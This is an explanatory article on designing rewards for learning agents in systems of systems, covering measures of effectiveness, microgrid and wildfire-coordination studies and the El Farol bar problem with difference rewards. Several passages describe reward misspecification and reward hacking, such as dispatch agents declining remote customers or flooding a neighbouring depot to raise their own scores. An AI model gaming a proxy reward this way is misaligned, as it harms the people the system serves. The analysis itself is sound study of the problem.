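# Rewarding one agent for the performance of a system of systems, and what goes wrong when the reward is misspecified

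## Systems of systems, their measures and learning agents

A system of systems is a set of independently run systems that together do something none of them could do alone. Examples include national power grids, air traffic networks and the Internet. One of the members may be controlled by a program that learns by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a reward, a number that is higher for better results. The designers care about the performance of the whole, but the program acts for only one member. The choice of reward determines whether a better score for that member also means a better result for the rest of the system.

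### What counts as a system of systems

Taken literally, the term "system of systems" covers almost everything. Even a personal computer would qualify, since its disk drive, monitor and processor are all systems. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, proposed two tests to exclude such cases. Operational independence means that each component could still do useful work for its own operators if separated from the rest. Managerial independence means that the components actually do run on their own, and that their owners acquire them separately and keep them running partly for their own purposes.

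An air defence network passes both tests if its radars, missile batteries and command centres can and do operate separately. A single missile fails them because its motor, body and sensor are of no use apart. The network would also fail the tests if one authority bought and ran all of it and removed the redundancy that lets the parts work alone. Size, complexity and geographic spread do not matter, so a network that fits on one warship can qualify. Maier's awkward case was the International Space Station. Separate national agencies were building its components, so NASA had limited means to make a partner deliver on time, yet most of the components could do little without the others. He attributed some of the project's troubles to this mismatch.

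The international standard *Systems and software engineering — Taxonomy of systems of systems* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2019) uses the term constituent system for a member of a system of systems that has its own development, management, goals and resources. A constituent system can belong to several systems of systems at once. A constituent agent is the learning program that controls a constituent system.

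Systems of systems differ in how much authority the centre has over the members. Maier distinguished three types on this basis, and Judith Dahmann and Kristen Baldwin, who both worked on American defence guidance, expanded his scheme to four in 2008. From the most central authority to the least, they are:

- Directed. A central owner builds and manages the whole for specific purposes, and the members normally put those purposes ahead of their own. Most integrated air defence networks are of this type.
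- Acknowledged. The whole has recognised objectives, a manager and a budget, but the members keep their own owners, objectives and budgets, so the manager has to negotiate every change. Most of the military programmes behind the Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) were of this type.
- Collaborative. The members cooperate more or less voluntarily towards purposes they have agreed on. On the Internet, a standards body writes the protocols and has no power to enforce them, though the large providers can decline to carry traffic that breaks them.
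- Virtual. There is no central authority and no agreed purpose. National economies are Maier's example.

According to *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in SEBoK, the systems engineering profession's online reference work, most real systems of systems combine types, and the combination may change over time. The Internet began as a directed system under a US defence research agency.

The type of system of systems determines who sets the reward. Maier observed that the designer of a directed system can require a component to act against its own advantage, at least to an extent. In a collaborative system that is unlikely to work, and "the mechanism and incentives for that collaboration must be designed in". The centre of a directed system can therefore set each learning agent's reward, while elsewhere the owners set the rewards and the centre has to use payments, penalties or agreements.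 Maier also mentioned another way to secure cooperation, which is to make each participant's well-being depend partly on that of the others. A closely related idea in machine learning is the team reward, which gives every agent the score of the whole system, unchanged.

### Measures of effectiveness and measures of performance

Engineers use two kinds of measure to score large systems. *Technical Measurement* (Roedler and Jones, 2005), a guide for the International Council on Systems Engineering, defines a measure of effectiveness (MOE) as a measure of how well a solution achieves its intended purpose in the environment where people will use it, under specified conditions. A measure of performance (MOP) describes a physical or functional attribute of a particular system, such as its speed or capacity.

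In a national delivery fleet, many depots work together to carry parcels across the country, each with its own manager, vans and local customers. The share of parcels that arrive by the promised day is a measure of effectiveness (MOE). The number of parcels per hour that a depot's sorting machine can handle is a measure of performance (MOP). An MOE is independent of the chosen solution, so the share of parcels on time would still be the right measure if the company replaced its vans with cargo bicycles and its sorting machines with people. The MOP would no longer apply, because there would be no sorting machines.

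A system can have excellent MOPs and a poor MOE. For example, a fast sorting machine does not help a parcel that then sits in a yard for two days. DOT&E's *Mission Focused Metrics Guidance*, from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, therefore asks for measures of mission accomplishment and warns against using a single subsystem's technical performance in their place. A MOP is still attractive as a reward, though. A depot can count sorted parcels within the hour, and the count depends mostly on what that depot does, whereas the share of parcels on time is known only days later and depends on every depot along the route.

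A system of systems usually has several MOEs, covering such things as mission performance, safety and availability, but a learning program needs a single number. Someone must therefore pick one measure or decide how to weight them. Roedler and Jones require only that an MOE be "closely related" to the achievement of the objective, so even a good one can diverge from it. Systems of systems are also hard to test from end to end, since the members change on separate schedules and no one may have the money or authority for a full trial. According to SEBoK's article, the only good measure of the whole often comes from actual operations, or else from estimates based on models and simulation. The number that designers use for training may therefore be a simulator's estimate of an MOE, which is one step further from the objective than the MOE itself.

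### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is the training of a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, which for a depot might be the parcels on the floor, the vans in the yard and the time of day. It takes an action, such as sending forty parcels to the next depot. The state then changes and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each possible action. Policies often start out random, and a learning algorithm adjusts them in the light of experience so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Since an action can have consequences much later, the training aims at the sum of present and future rewards:

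R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A low discount factor can by itself make a policy short-sighted, for instance if the trouble a depot causes elsewhere takes many steps to affect the depot itself.

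The learning algorithm works from the rewards alone, so it will not recover any purpose the designers had in mind that the rewards do not reflect.

Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that, in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), agents that each maximise an individual reward may not produce an efficient collective outcome. The result of one agent's action also depends on what the others do. A depot that sends out the same forty parcels in the same state may get a different reward next month because its neighbours have changed their policies. Most learning algorithms assume that the reward for an action in a given state does not change in this way.

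Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each agent or action contributed to a shared result. The problem arises over time, as when a parcel arrives late on Friday and the mistake could lie in any decision since Monday. It also arises among agents. If every depot's reward depends on the fleet's average delivery time, one depot can improve its dispatching on a day when snow slows forty others and still receive a lower reward. The effect of the better dispatching will eventually be distinguishable from the noise, but with hundreds of depots this may take a very large number of days. One remedy is the difference reward, which is the whole system's score minus the score it would have had without the agent.

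### From goal to measure to reward

Three things now need to be kept apart. The intended goal is what the designers want from the whole, whether or not anyone can measure it. The system measure, G, is the number that scores the whole. The agent reward, gᵢ, is the number that agent i learns to increase. They form a chain:

intended goal → G → gᵢ

Each arrow stands for a choice, and either choice can be wrong independently of the other. The delivery fleet can illustrate both errors, with invented figures. Suppose the intended goal is to deliver every customer's parcel promptly, and the company's system measure G is average delivery time with the sign reversed, so that a higher G is better.

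The first example concerns the arrow from G to gᵢ. Depot A earns one point for each parcel it sends to depot B. Depot B can sort 500 parcels an hour while its floor is clear, but only 400 when overflow gets in the way. If A sends 500 an hour, B keeps up. But A can send 800, and training will push it towards that rate because its reward would rise from 500 points an hour to 800. B's floor then fills up and its output drops to 400. Parcels that would have waited at A now wait at B, and 100 fewer reach the vans every hour. Average delivery time gets longer, so G falls even though A's reward has risen by 60 per cent.

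G can be a poor measure of the goal. Suppose that out of every 100 parcels, 95 go to addresses in town and take one day, and five go to remote farms and take five days. The average is 1.2 days. If the dispatch programs can decline orders, they can reduce the average to one day by declining the five for the farms. G improves, but five customers get nothing. This can happen even if each depot's reward rises exactly when G improves.

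Both numbers in the example are proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for something that is hard to measure. Average delivery time stands in for good service, and parcels sent out stand in for a depot's contribution to average delivery time. Most proxies are inexact, but an inexact proxy can still be harmless if it ranks behaviours in the right order. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy reward, and say that reward misspecification occurs whenever r̃ fails to preserve the preference ordering that r* induces. Doubling every reward preserves the order, so it is not a misspecification in this sense. Average delivery time is misspecified because it ranks a fleet that turns farms away above a fleet that serves them.

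Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy but does worse on the intended goal. Misspecification is a property of the reward and hacking is a behaviour of the trained agent, so a reward can be misspecified without being hacked. For example, the flaw in average delivery time may never show if the dispatch programs cannot decline orders. Wang and colleagues connect hacking with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On their account, high proxy scores accompany real quality early in training, but this link breaks down as stronger optimisation pushes the agent towards unusual behaviour for which the proxy was never a good measure. Their survey covers single models that answer prompts, where there is one step from objective to reward. A system of systems has two steps, from the goal to G and from G to gᵢ, and an error in either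 or both can leave the reward misspecified.

Fully closing one gap leaves the other open. Suppose the company counts a declined parcel as thirty days late. Turning the farms away now gives an average of 2.45 days instead of 1.2, and G again ranks the two policies as the customers would. But depot A still earns points per parcel, so it keeps flooding depot B. Now suppose the company instead leaves G alone and gives A an aligned reward, meaning that a change in A's own action raises the reward exactly when it raises G. The flooding stops, but A's training now favours turning the farms away. This leaves the farms worse off than under the old reward, when A earned a point for their parcels like any others and had no reason to decline them. Two errors can partly cancel, so correcting only one can make some outcomes worse.

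A gap between gᵢ and G is also easier to notice than a gap between G and the goal. Designers already collect both gᵢ and G, so they can see the agent's reward rising while the system measure stalls or falls. If G departs from the goal, however, every number they collect may be improving, and the evidence has to come from outside the measures, for example from a farmer who calls to ask where the parcel is.

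The nine cases are microgrids and firefighting aircraft, a model of a crowded bar, air traffic, the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft, traffic signals, supply chains, a boat-racing game, automated cars at a motorway merge, and teams of language models. The first six mainly concern the step from G to gᵢ, and the last of these, supply chains, has members with separate owners. The boat race and the motorway merge concern scores that do not match the goal. The language models come last because their designers train another model to supply the rewards, which puts both steps in question.

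## Microgrids and firefighting aircraft: rewards taken from mission measures

Two studies in systems engineering built rewards directly from measures of effectiveness (MOEs). In one, each microgrid on a power grid has its own learning agent, and the grid's MOEs help determine which of that agent's actions earn a reward. In the other, a single program directs ten firefighting aircraft, and its reward is the change in an MOE for the whole mission.

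### A learning agent in each microgrid

A microgrid is a small local power network that generates some of its own electricity and is also connected to the main grid. Raman and Murugesan (2022) used a power grid with several microgrids as their example in *Framework for Complex SoS Emergent Behavior Evolution Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One had a solar array and a diesel generator, and another had a wind turbine and battery storage. Each served some customers with fixed demand and some with variable demand.

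The microgrids and the grid each have their own MOEs, and the framework links the two sets with a matrix that records how the MOEs of a constituent system bear on those of the whole. In its abstract, *Framework for Complex SoS Emergent Behavior* (2022), a webinar on the same work, says that this relationship "relates and ranks" the two sets. Emergent behaviour here means whatever arises from the interactions among the members. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, observes the grid's MOEs and learns to label this behaviour as positive or negative. Each microgrid also contains a learning agent, and the matrix supplies the range of actions that the designers want from the agent.

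In the experiments, the agent's action was a single number between 0 and 1. The agent learned by deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm that trains two neural networks together, one to choose the action and the other to estimate how much reward will follow. The first experiment added a microgrid to the grid. Its agent received a reward of 200 or more for an action between 0.1 and 0.4, and minus 100 for an action below 0.1.

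The second experiment changed the desired behaviour after the agent had learned it. At first, the agent received a reward of 150 or more for an action between 0.2 and 0.6, and minus 100 for an action below 0.1. The designers then changed the desired range to between 0.59 and 0.9. They tested one version with a reward of 200 for the new range, an increase, and another with a reward of 50, a decrease. In both versions, the agent received minus 100 for an action below 0.3.

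### The band stands in for the grid

None of these rewards depends directly on how the grid performs. An agent in the first experiment that chooses 0.25 receives at least 200 whether or not the region has power. The grid's MOEs affect the rewards through the band, which the designers set beforehand using the matrix. In the previous section's terms, the band is a proxy for the system measure G, which is itself a proxy for the intended goal.

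An invented example shows how the proxy can fail. Suppose the action is the share of its spare capacity that a microgrid sends to the main grid. Ten microgrids have one megawatt to spare each, and the main grid is three megawatts short. A band around 0.3 is correct, because ten microgrids at 0.3 supply the missing three megawatts. If twenty more such microgrids join and their agents have the same band, the thirty together send nine megawatts where the grid needs three, and every agent still receives its full reward.

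One large advantage of the band is that each agent's reward depends only on its own action, so credit does not have to be assigned among them. The designers have in effect assigned it in advance by deciding what each member should contribute. The reward is therefore only as good as their knowledge of the grid, and it can become wrong when the grid changes.

Raman and Murugesan wanted agents that could follow such changes. Agents adapted faster when the new band overlapped the old one or differed from it moderately, but after a drastic change they could not learn the new behaviour within a reasonable number of training episodes. This is probably because an agent explores mostly near the actions it already takes. If the new band is far away and the reward does not rise gradually on the way there, the agent cannot learn from its experience which way to move. The two bands in the second experiment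 overlapped only between 0.59 and 0.6, but an agent already working near 0.6 could find the new one by chance.

If the old band still gave a reward of 150 or more while the new band gave 50, an agent would do best by ignoring the change. The designers therefore have to remove the old reward as well as add the new one. Someone also has to notice that the old band is out of date, which an agent's reward will not show.

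The slides for the same webinar, MITRE's *SoSECIE Webinar* (2023), included a small example of an agent moving between squares. It compared an agent rewarded only on its own system's MOEs with agents whose rewards also included the MOEs of the whole system of systems. Raman and Murugesan also planned to replace the matrix with a neural network that would supply the rewards. This might save the designers from redrawing each band by hand, but the network would have to represent accurately how a microgrid affects the grid.

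### One coordinator for ten aircraft

The firefighting study, *Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026), bases its reward on the mission's outcome instead of a list of desirable actions. It uses a wildfire simulation from DLR, the German Aerospace Center. An earlier paper, *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026), tried the same kind of reward with two air tankers in a single scenario. The larger study has five seaplanes and five electric aircraft that take off vertically. A seaplane carries 1,300 kilograms of water and can fly for seven hours, but it needs a long stretch of open water to reload. An electric aircraft carries 360 kilograms and can fly for at most 27 minutes, but it can refill from a pond close to the fire.

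Each fire starts at a random point in a four-square-kilometre zone of a map ten kilometres on each side. One map shows Palisades, the coastal Californian town that burned in January 2025, and another shows a hypothetical town in the Pyrenees. The aircraft leave their bases an hour after ignition in Palisades and half an hour after it in the Pyrenees.

Every ten minutes, the coordinator receives 69 numbers that describe the weather, the fire and the positions of the aircraft, then assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics. A tactic specifies what to protect, how to follow the fire and how to place the drop. For example, a tactic might be to protect urban areas, follow the fastest-moving part of the front and drop water directly on the flames. With ten aircraft, there are about two trillion possible sets of orders at each step. The episode ends when the fire is out, when it crosses the edge of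 the map, or after 24 hours (144 steps).

The MOE at step t is:

MOEₜ = 1 − 0.25 × (Aₜ/Aₘₐₓ + Kₜ/Kₘₐₓ + Eₜ/Eₘₐₓ + Cₜ/Cₘₐₓ) − Bₜ

Here A is the burnt area, K its cost in euros, E the emissions of carbon dioxide and C the number of deaths, all counted from the start of the fire. The maximum under each is the most damage the scenario allows, so the maximum number of deaths is the region's whole population. B is 1 if the fire has escaped from the map and 0 otherwise. A mission with almost no damage scores close to 1, and one that loses everything and lets the fire escape scores −1. The reward at each step is the change in this score:

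rₜ = MOEₜ − MOEₜ₋₁

If the burnt area and other damage lower the MOE from 0.98 to 0.97 over ten minutes, the reward for those ten minutes is −0.01. Çetinkaya and colleagues call the MOE "notional" and present the study as a proof of concept, so it would be unfair to read the formula as a recommendation to fire services. It is still a useful example because they describe every step from outcome to reward.

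The coordinator learned by proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that improves a policy through many updates and limits how much each one can change it. The team ran 128 copies of the simulation in parallel and trained each coordinator for 150,000 episodes. One coordinator trained only on Palisades, one only on the Pyrenees, and a joint coordinator on both, with half of the parallel copies on each map.

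### Results at home and in new places

The team compared the coordinators with two simple alternatives. The random alternative gave every aircraft a new tactic every ten minutes, and the fixed rule sent the electric aircraft to protect water sources and the seaplanes to protect urban areas throughout the mission. All five approaches faced the same 1,000 fires on each map. A third map, the Greek island of Salamis, was new to every coordinator.

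| Approach | Mean MOE, Palisades | Mean MOE, Pyrenees | Mean MOE, Salamis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Palisades coordinator | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Pyrenees coordinator | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Joint coordinator | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

On its own map, each coordinator beat both random tactics and the fixed rule. A fire counted as contained if it did not cross the edge of the map, even if it was still burning after 24 hours. The Palisades coordinator contained 98.1 per cent of fires, against 87.9 per cent for random tactics. On the much harder Pyrenees map, the coordinator contained 15.5 per cent, against 5.5 per cent for random tactics and 7.5 per cent for the fixed rule.

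The Palisades coordinator did not transfer to other regions. In the Pyrenees it contained 6.2 per cent of fires and did no better than random tactics overall, and in Salamis it had the lowest mean of all five. The Pyrenees coordinator kept most of its advantage in Palisades. The paper's text at one point calls the 0.029 gap between the two coordinators in Palisades statistically insignificant, but its table of paired tests gives a p-value of 0.0012, so the gap, though small, is probably real.

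Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that Palisades is too easy. Random tactics contain seven fires in eight there, so most episodes end with nearly the same score whatever the coordinator does, and the reward carries little information about which tactics are good. In the Pyrenees, the choice of tactics more often determines whether a fire escapes. The joint coordinator had the highest mean on all three maps, but its lead over the Pyrenees coordinator in the Pyrenees was negligible.

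The same brittleness appeared within one map when the team trained another Pyrenees coordinator on fires that always began at the same point. It averaged 0.927 on those fires but −0.069 when the ignition point varied. The study with two tankers also used one fixed ignition point, so its results may not hold for fires that start elsewhere.

The trained coordinators also did worse in Palisades when the team made the air 5 °C hotter, lowered the humidity by ten percentage points and increased the wind by a fifth. Their means fell from at least 0.943 to between 0.326 and 0.380, still well above those of the fixed rule (0.148) and random tactics (0.116).

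A coordinator trained for 75,000 episodes in Palisades and then 75,000 in the Pyrenees did worse on both maps than the coordinator trained on the two together. It may have partly forgotten Palisades by the end of training, but that would not explain its weaker result in the Pyrenees.

These failures are different from reward misspecification. The reward formula was the same on each map, and a policy can fail in a new place even if its reward matches the goal exactly. Rewriting the reward because the Palisades coordinator failed in Salamis would probably be fixing the wrong thing. But the formula also has problems that better training scenarios would not remove.

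### How many deaths equal a hectare

The four kinds of damage have equal weights, but each is measured as a fraction of its own maximum. Losing 1 per cent of the population lowers the MOE by 0.0025, and so does burning 1 per cent of the maximum area. The exchange rates below follow from the formula and the maxima that Çetinkaya and colleagues list for each map, but they do not appear in the paper.

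In Palisades the maximums are 300,000 deaths and 9,087 burnt hectares, so one per cent is 3,000 deaths or about 91 hectares, and 33 deaths count as much as one burnt hectare. According to the study, the real Palisades fire killed 12 people. Those deaths would lower the MOE as much as burning just over a third of a hectare.

The Pyrenees map has 10,000 people and 9,938 hectares, so one death counts for about as much as one hectare. A death in the Pyrenees lowers the MOE thirty times as much as a death in Palisades. Probably nobody intended this. Dividing by the maximum puts every scenario on the same scale, which makes scores easier to compare, but it also makes each person count for less in a larger town.

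The calculation does not account for the links between the four kinds of damage. When a block of houses burns, the burnt area, the cost and the deaths all rise, so a coordinator has more reason to protect the block than the casualty term alone provides. Burning forest adds to both the burnt area and the emissions. The exchange rate matters most when the aircraft can save either a small settlement or a large stretch of forest, but not both.

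The escape penalty has the largest weight in the formula. An escape lowers the score by 1, as much as all four kinds of damage combined at their maximum. A contained fire that killed a tenth of the population and did no other damage would score 0.975, while an escaped fire that killed nobody would score at most 0.

This penalty also accounts for most of the coordinators' gains over random tactics, as can be calculated from the published averages. In Palisades, random tactics let 12.1 per cent of fires escape, which lowered the mean by 0.121. The mean was 0.860, so all other damage lowered it by only about 0.019. With the Palisades coordinator, escapes lowered the mean by 0.019 and other damage by about 0.009. Fewer escapes therefore produced roughly 0.10 of the total gain of 0.11. By the same calculation, fewer escapes produced about 0.10 of the local coordinator's gain of 0.14 in the Pyrenees.

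So the strange weight given to a life probably made little difference to these results. It would matter more with a fleet that could contain nearly every fire, because the remaining choices would then mostly concern what burns inside the map. Çetinkaya and colleagues varied the ignition point, weather, scenario and training order, but not the weights, so there is no direct evidence either way.

### Discounting and the last hours of a fire

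The MOE also differs from the quantity that training increases, because the study set the discount factor at 0.99. The calculation below is again based on the published settings and is not one of the study's findings.

Without discounting, the rewards over an episode would add up to the final MOE minus the MOE at the start, because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The coordinator cannot change the starting value, so more total reward would always mean a better final MOE. With discounting, the total for a full episode is:

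r₁ + 0.99r₂ + 0.99²r₃ + … + 0.99¹⁴³r₁₄₄

Since 0.99¹⁴³ is about 0.24, damage in the last ten minutes counts for about a quarter as much as the same damage in the first ten. The weight on damage falls to half after eleven and a half hours. Apart from the starting value, the learner's objective for a full episode is therefore 24 per cent the final MOE and 76 per cent a weighted average of the MOE at earlier steps. As a result, the coordinator learns partly to keep the MOE high during the episode, even if it ends lower.

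Discounting can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose one plan loses 0.10 of the MOE in the first ten minutes and nothing more, while another loses nothing until the last ten minutes and then loses 0.30. The first plan ends with an MOE 0.20 higher, but its discounted loss is 0.10 and the second plan's is only about 0.07, so training favours the worse plan.

Building a suppression line ahead of a fire can involve a similar trade-off, because some ground burns while the aircraft work on the line. Discounting gives this early loss more weight relative to the later benefit. This doesn't necessarily change the decision, because preventing an otherwise certain escape is still worth 0.24 at the last step, which is more than most early losses inside the map.

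The effect may be stronger in the Pyrenees, where most fires escape under every policy. Delaying an escape from the fifth hour to the tenth reduces its discounted penalty from about 0.75 to 0.55, but the penalty in the final MOE stays at 1. A coordinator could therefore improve its return by slowing fires that it will never contain. Real fire services might welcome the delay because it gives people more time to leave, but the MOE doesn't measure it. In this respect, the discounted reward may accidentally be closer to the intended goal than the MOE.

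Because episodes lasted at most 144 steps, the designers could have removed the discount. Training might then have been slower, since learning is often noisier when distant rewards count in full. They could also have used potential-based shaping (discussed further with the boat race), which rewards changes in a score and accounts for the discount when calculating them.

### Rewarding the member or the coordinator

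The microgrid framework puts a learner inside each constituent system, whereas the firefighting study leaves the aircraft unchanged and trains one program to coordinate them. Because only that program learns, no aircraft can raise a reward of its own at the expense of the fleet. The coordinator still faces the credit assignment problem, because it gives ten orders at once, receives a single reward, and has to learn over many episodes which orders helped. Training on 150,000 simulated fires made this possible, and no fire service could provide that many real ones.

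The coordinator tells an aircraft what kind of place to protect, but the aircraft still chooses its own target. Each class of aircraft has weights for several priorities, and each aircraft uses them to score the burning positions and flies to the one with the highest score. *SoSID Toolkit Manual* (Kalliatakis, Naeem and Cigal, 2025) lists such weights for an early version of DLR's simulation software. The priorities include closeness to water, residential areas, flammable ground and slopes where the fire would spread faster.

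On this basis, Çetinkaya and colleagues argue that the fleet passes Maier's test of managerial independence. They imagine that a federal agency might own the seaplanes and the State of California the electric aircraft, each with its own priorities. The simulation captures little of this independence. The preferences are fixed numbers, and no owner can refuse an order, withdraw an aircraft or ask for payment. One tactic bypasses the preferences, since an aircraft ordered to help build a suppression line does not score targets.

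The study classifies the fleet as a directed system of systems, where such orders are reasonable. Its results also depend on the agencies' preferences staying the same. If one agency changed its priorities after training, the same order would send its aircraft to different fires, and the coordinator might be as brittle as it was on a new map. If members could refuse orders, a coordinator would need incentives to influence them, like those available to some managers in the supply chain case.

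## The bar problem: equal shares, the team score and the marginal contribution

In the firefighting study, a single program learned for the whole fleet. Much of the theory on how to reward many separate learners comes from a model of people deciding when to go to a bar.

The economist Brian Arthur published the original model in 1994. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) gives its rules. Each week, people decide independently whether to visit a bar in Santa Fe. A visit is enjoyable if attendance stays below a threshold and unpleasant otherwise, and staying at home is worth zero. Nobody can consult the others beforehand, so each person must predict attendance from past weeks. Any prediction that most people share will be wrong; for example, if most people expect a quiet night, they go and the bar is full.

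In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) used a variant of the model to compare rewards. They worked at NASA's Ames Research Center and had in mind large groups of machines with little central control, such as satellites, planetary rovers and network routers.

### Seven nights and 168 agents

In the NASA version, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights every week, and none of them can stay at home. A night with y visitors has the value:

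v(y) = y × exp(−y/6)

An empty bar is worth nothing. Its value rises to about 2.21 with six visitors, then falls towards zero as the bar fills up. The system measure G for a week is the sum of the seven values.

There are 168 agents, and six visitors on each of the seven nights would take only 42 of them. The best arrangement is therefore to have six visitors on each of six nights and to send the other 132 agents to the seventh. The six good nights are together worth about 13.2, and the crowded night adds almost nothing. An even split of 24 visitors a night totals only about 3.1.

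Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward for each of the seven nights. At the end of the week, it moves the estimate for the night it attended towards the reward it received. It picks nights partly at random, favouring those with higher estimates, and the randomness declines over time. Wolpert and his co-authors deliberately chose this simple method and used the same settings with every reward, so differences in the results should come from the rewards.

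They compared three:

- Equal share. The visitors on each night divide its value equally, so each receives exp(−y/6).
- Team reward. Every agent receives G.
- Difference reward. Each agent receives G minus what G would have been if that agent had attended no night.

In symbols, the difference reward of agent i is:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here z stands for the choices of all the agents, and z₋ᵢ for those choices without agent i's. In the bar problem, the terms for the six nights the agent did not attend cancel, which leaves v(y) − v(y − 1) for the night it did attend. The NASA group called this the "wonderful life" reward, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would be if he had never existed. *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains* (Agogino and Tumer, 2005) uses the name "difference reward" for the same formula.

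### Why equal shares pull the agents apart

Equal shares add up to exactly G, so any change that raises every agent's share must also raise the total. But Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, warn that a system with this property can still move towards its worst total. Their example is rush-hour traffic, where total travel time is the sum of the drivers' own times, yet drivers who each try to get home quickly produce a jam. This can happen because each learner chooses only its own action, and some choices benefit it at the others' expense.

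The best arrangement of the bar shows how this happens. Suppose one of the 132 agents on the crowded night considers moving to a night with six visitors. The formula for a night's value gives the following rewards:

| Reward | If the agent stays | If the agent moves | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal share | 0.00 | 0.31 | +0.31 |
| Team reward | 13.24 | 13.22 | −0.03 |
| Difference reward | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

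The move lowers G by about 0.03, but an agent with an equal share gains 0.31 from it. All 132 agents on the crowded night have the same incentive to move, so the best arrangement does not last.

The seventh visitor's share of 0.31 doesn't reflect the loss to the other six. Each of their shares falls from 0.37 to 0.31, so together they lose about 0.34, more than the newcomer gains. The difference reward, v(y) − v(y − 1), equals an agent's own share minus the loss its presence causes the other visitors.

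Agogino and Tumer measure the degree of alignment as the fraction of an agent's alternative actions for which its reward and G change in the same direction. In the best arrangement, equal shares are fully aligned for the 36 agents on good nights, since any move lowers both the agent's share and G. For the 132 agents on the crowded night, the degree of alignment is zero, because moving to any of the six other nights raises the agent's share and lowers G.

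### The proof that the difference reward is aligned

The proof takes two lines. Let agent i change its action, so that z becomes z′, while all the others keep theirs:

1. The subtracted term G(z₋ᵢ) leaves out agent i's action, so it is the same before and after the change.
2. The change in reward is therefore [G(z′) − G(z₋ᵢ)] − [G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)] = G(z′) − G(z), which is the change in G.

The proof requires only that the subtracted term not depend on what agent i does. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, point out that any such term preserves alignment. A designer can remove the agent from the calculation or replace its action with a fixed default. The default need not be an action the agent could actually take. For an agent with three possible actions, it could be one third of each. Tumer and Agogino report that a default close to the agent's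 average behaviour usually gives better results than removing the agent, because it cancels more of the other agents' effect on the reward.

They also note a similarity to older ideas in economics, such as Vickrey tolls, which charge people for the costs they impose on others. The NASA group did not need such charges because it could set its agents' rewards directly.

### Learnability

The team reward is aligned too, because it is G itself. Its weakness is noise, as it was for the depot on the snowy day. If all 168 agents choose their nights at random, as they more or less do in the early weeks, G averages about 3.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 from week to week. One agent's switch to another night typically changes G by only a few hundredths.

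With the difference reward, the other agents' random choices make the reward for a given night vary by only about 0.03, which is roughly the size of the effect the agent has to detect. (These figures follow from the formula for a night's value and do not appear in the papers.)

Learnability measures how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own actions compared with those of all the others. Agogino and Tumer define it as a ratio:

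learnability of gᵢ = |change in gᵢ when only agent i acts differently| ÷ |change in gᵢ when only the others act differently|

The top of the fraction is the signal and the bottom is the noise. The difference reward has the same signal as the team reward, since the subtracted term does not depend on the agent, but it usually has less noise. Wolpert and Tumer calculated that, with the agents evenly split over the seven nights, the difference reward is about 11 times as learnable as the team reward. Their formula gives about 23 for 168 agents, so they may have made an arithmetic error, but the difference reward is much more learnable by either figure.

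High learnability is easy to achieve if alignment doesn't matter. Agogino and Tumer studied simulated rovers that observe points of interest on a plain, where only the closest observation of each point counts towards G. One of their rewards credited each rover with everything it would have observed alone. No other rover can affect this reward, so its learnability is infinite, but two rovers observing the same point both get credit when only one observation counts towards G. The microgrids' bands are equally learnable and can fail in a similar way.

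In general, a reward cannot be both perfectly aligned and perfectly learnable. If the effect of an agent's action on G depends on what the other agents do, as in the bar problem, an aligned reward must depend on them too, which makes it harder to learn from. The difference reward stays aligned and removes much of the dependence on other agents that alignment doesn't require.

### Results over 50 runs

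The NASA group ran each reward 50 times and averaged the results. With equal shares, G was poor and got worse as the agents learned. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999), a companion paper by the same three researchers, reports that by week 2,000 the agents with equal shares had spread themselves almost evenly over the seven nights, with an average total of 3.25. Random choice would give slightly more, about 3.5.

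An even split is stable under equal shares. Each agent receives about 0.018, but one that switches nights would receive about 0.016, because its new night would be more crowded than its old one was. An aligned reward would make the same move worthwhile, because moving one agent between two nights with 24 visitors each raises G by about 0.006. Repeating such moves would sacrifice one night to improve the others.

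By week 2,000, the agents with the difference reward had found the best arrangement, with six agents on each of six nights and 132 on the seventh. Their average total was 13.05, compared with 6.01 for the agents with the team reward. The agents with the team reward eventually reached the best total, but it took them 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward.

In another version, only one of the seven nights had any value. An agent rewarded with an equal share does best to attend that night however crowded it is, because the other nights are worth nothing. The result is a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals overuse a shared resource until it is worth almost nothing to any of them. With the team reward, the agents took 1,250 weeks to converge. Wolpert and colleagues describe this as more than four times as long as with the difference reward in one paper,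 and as five times as long in its companion. The team reward worked well with few agents but worse as their number grew, while the number of agents had little effect on results with the difference reward.

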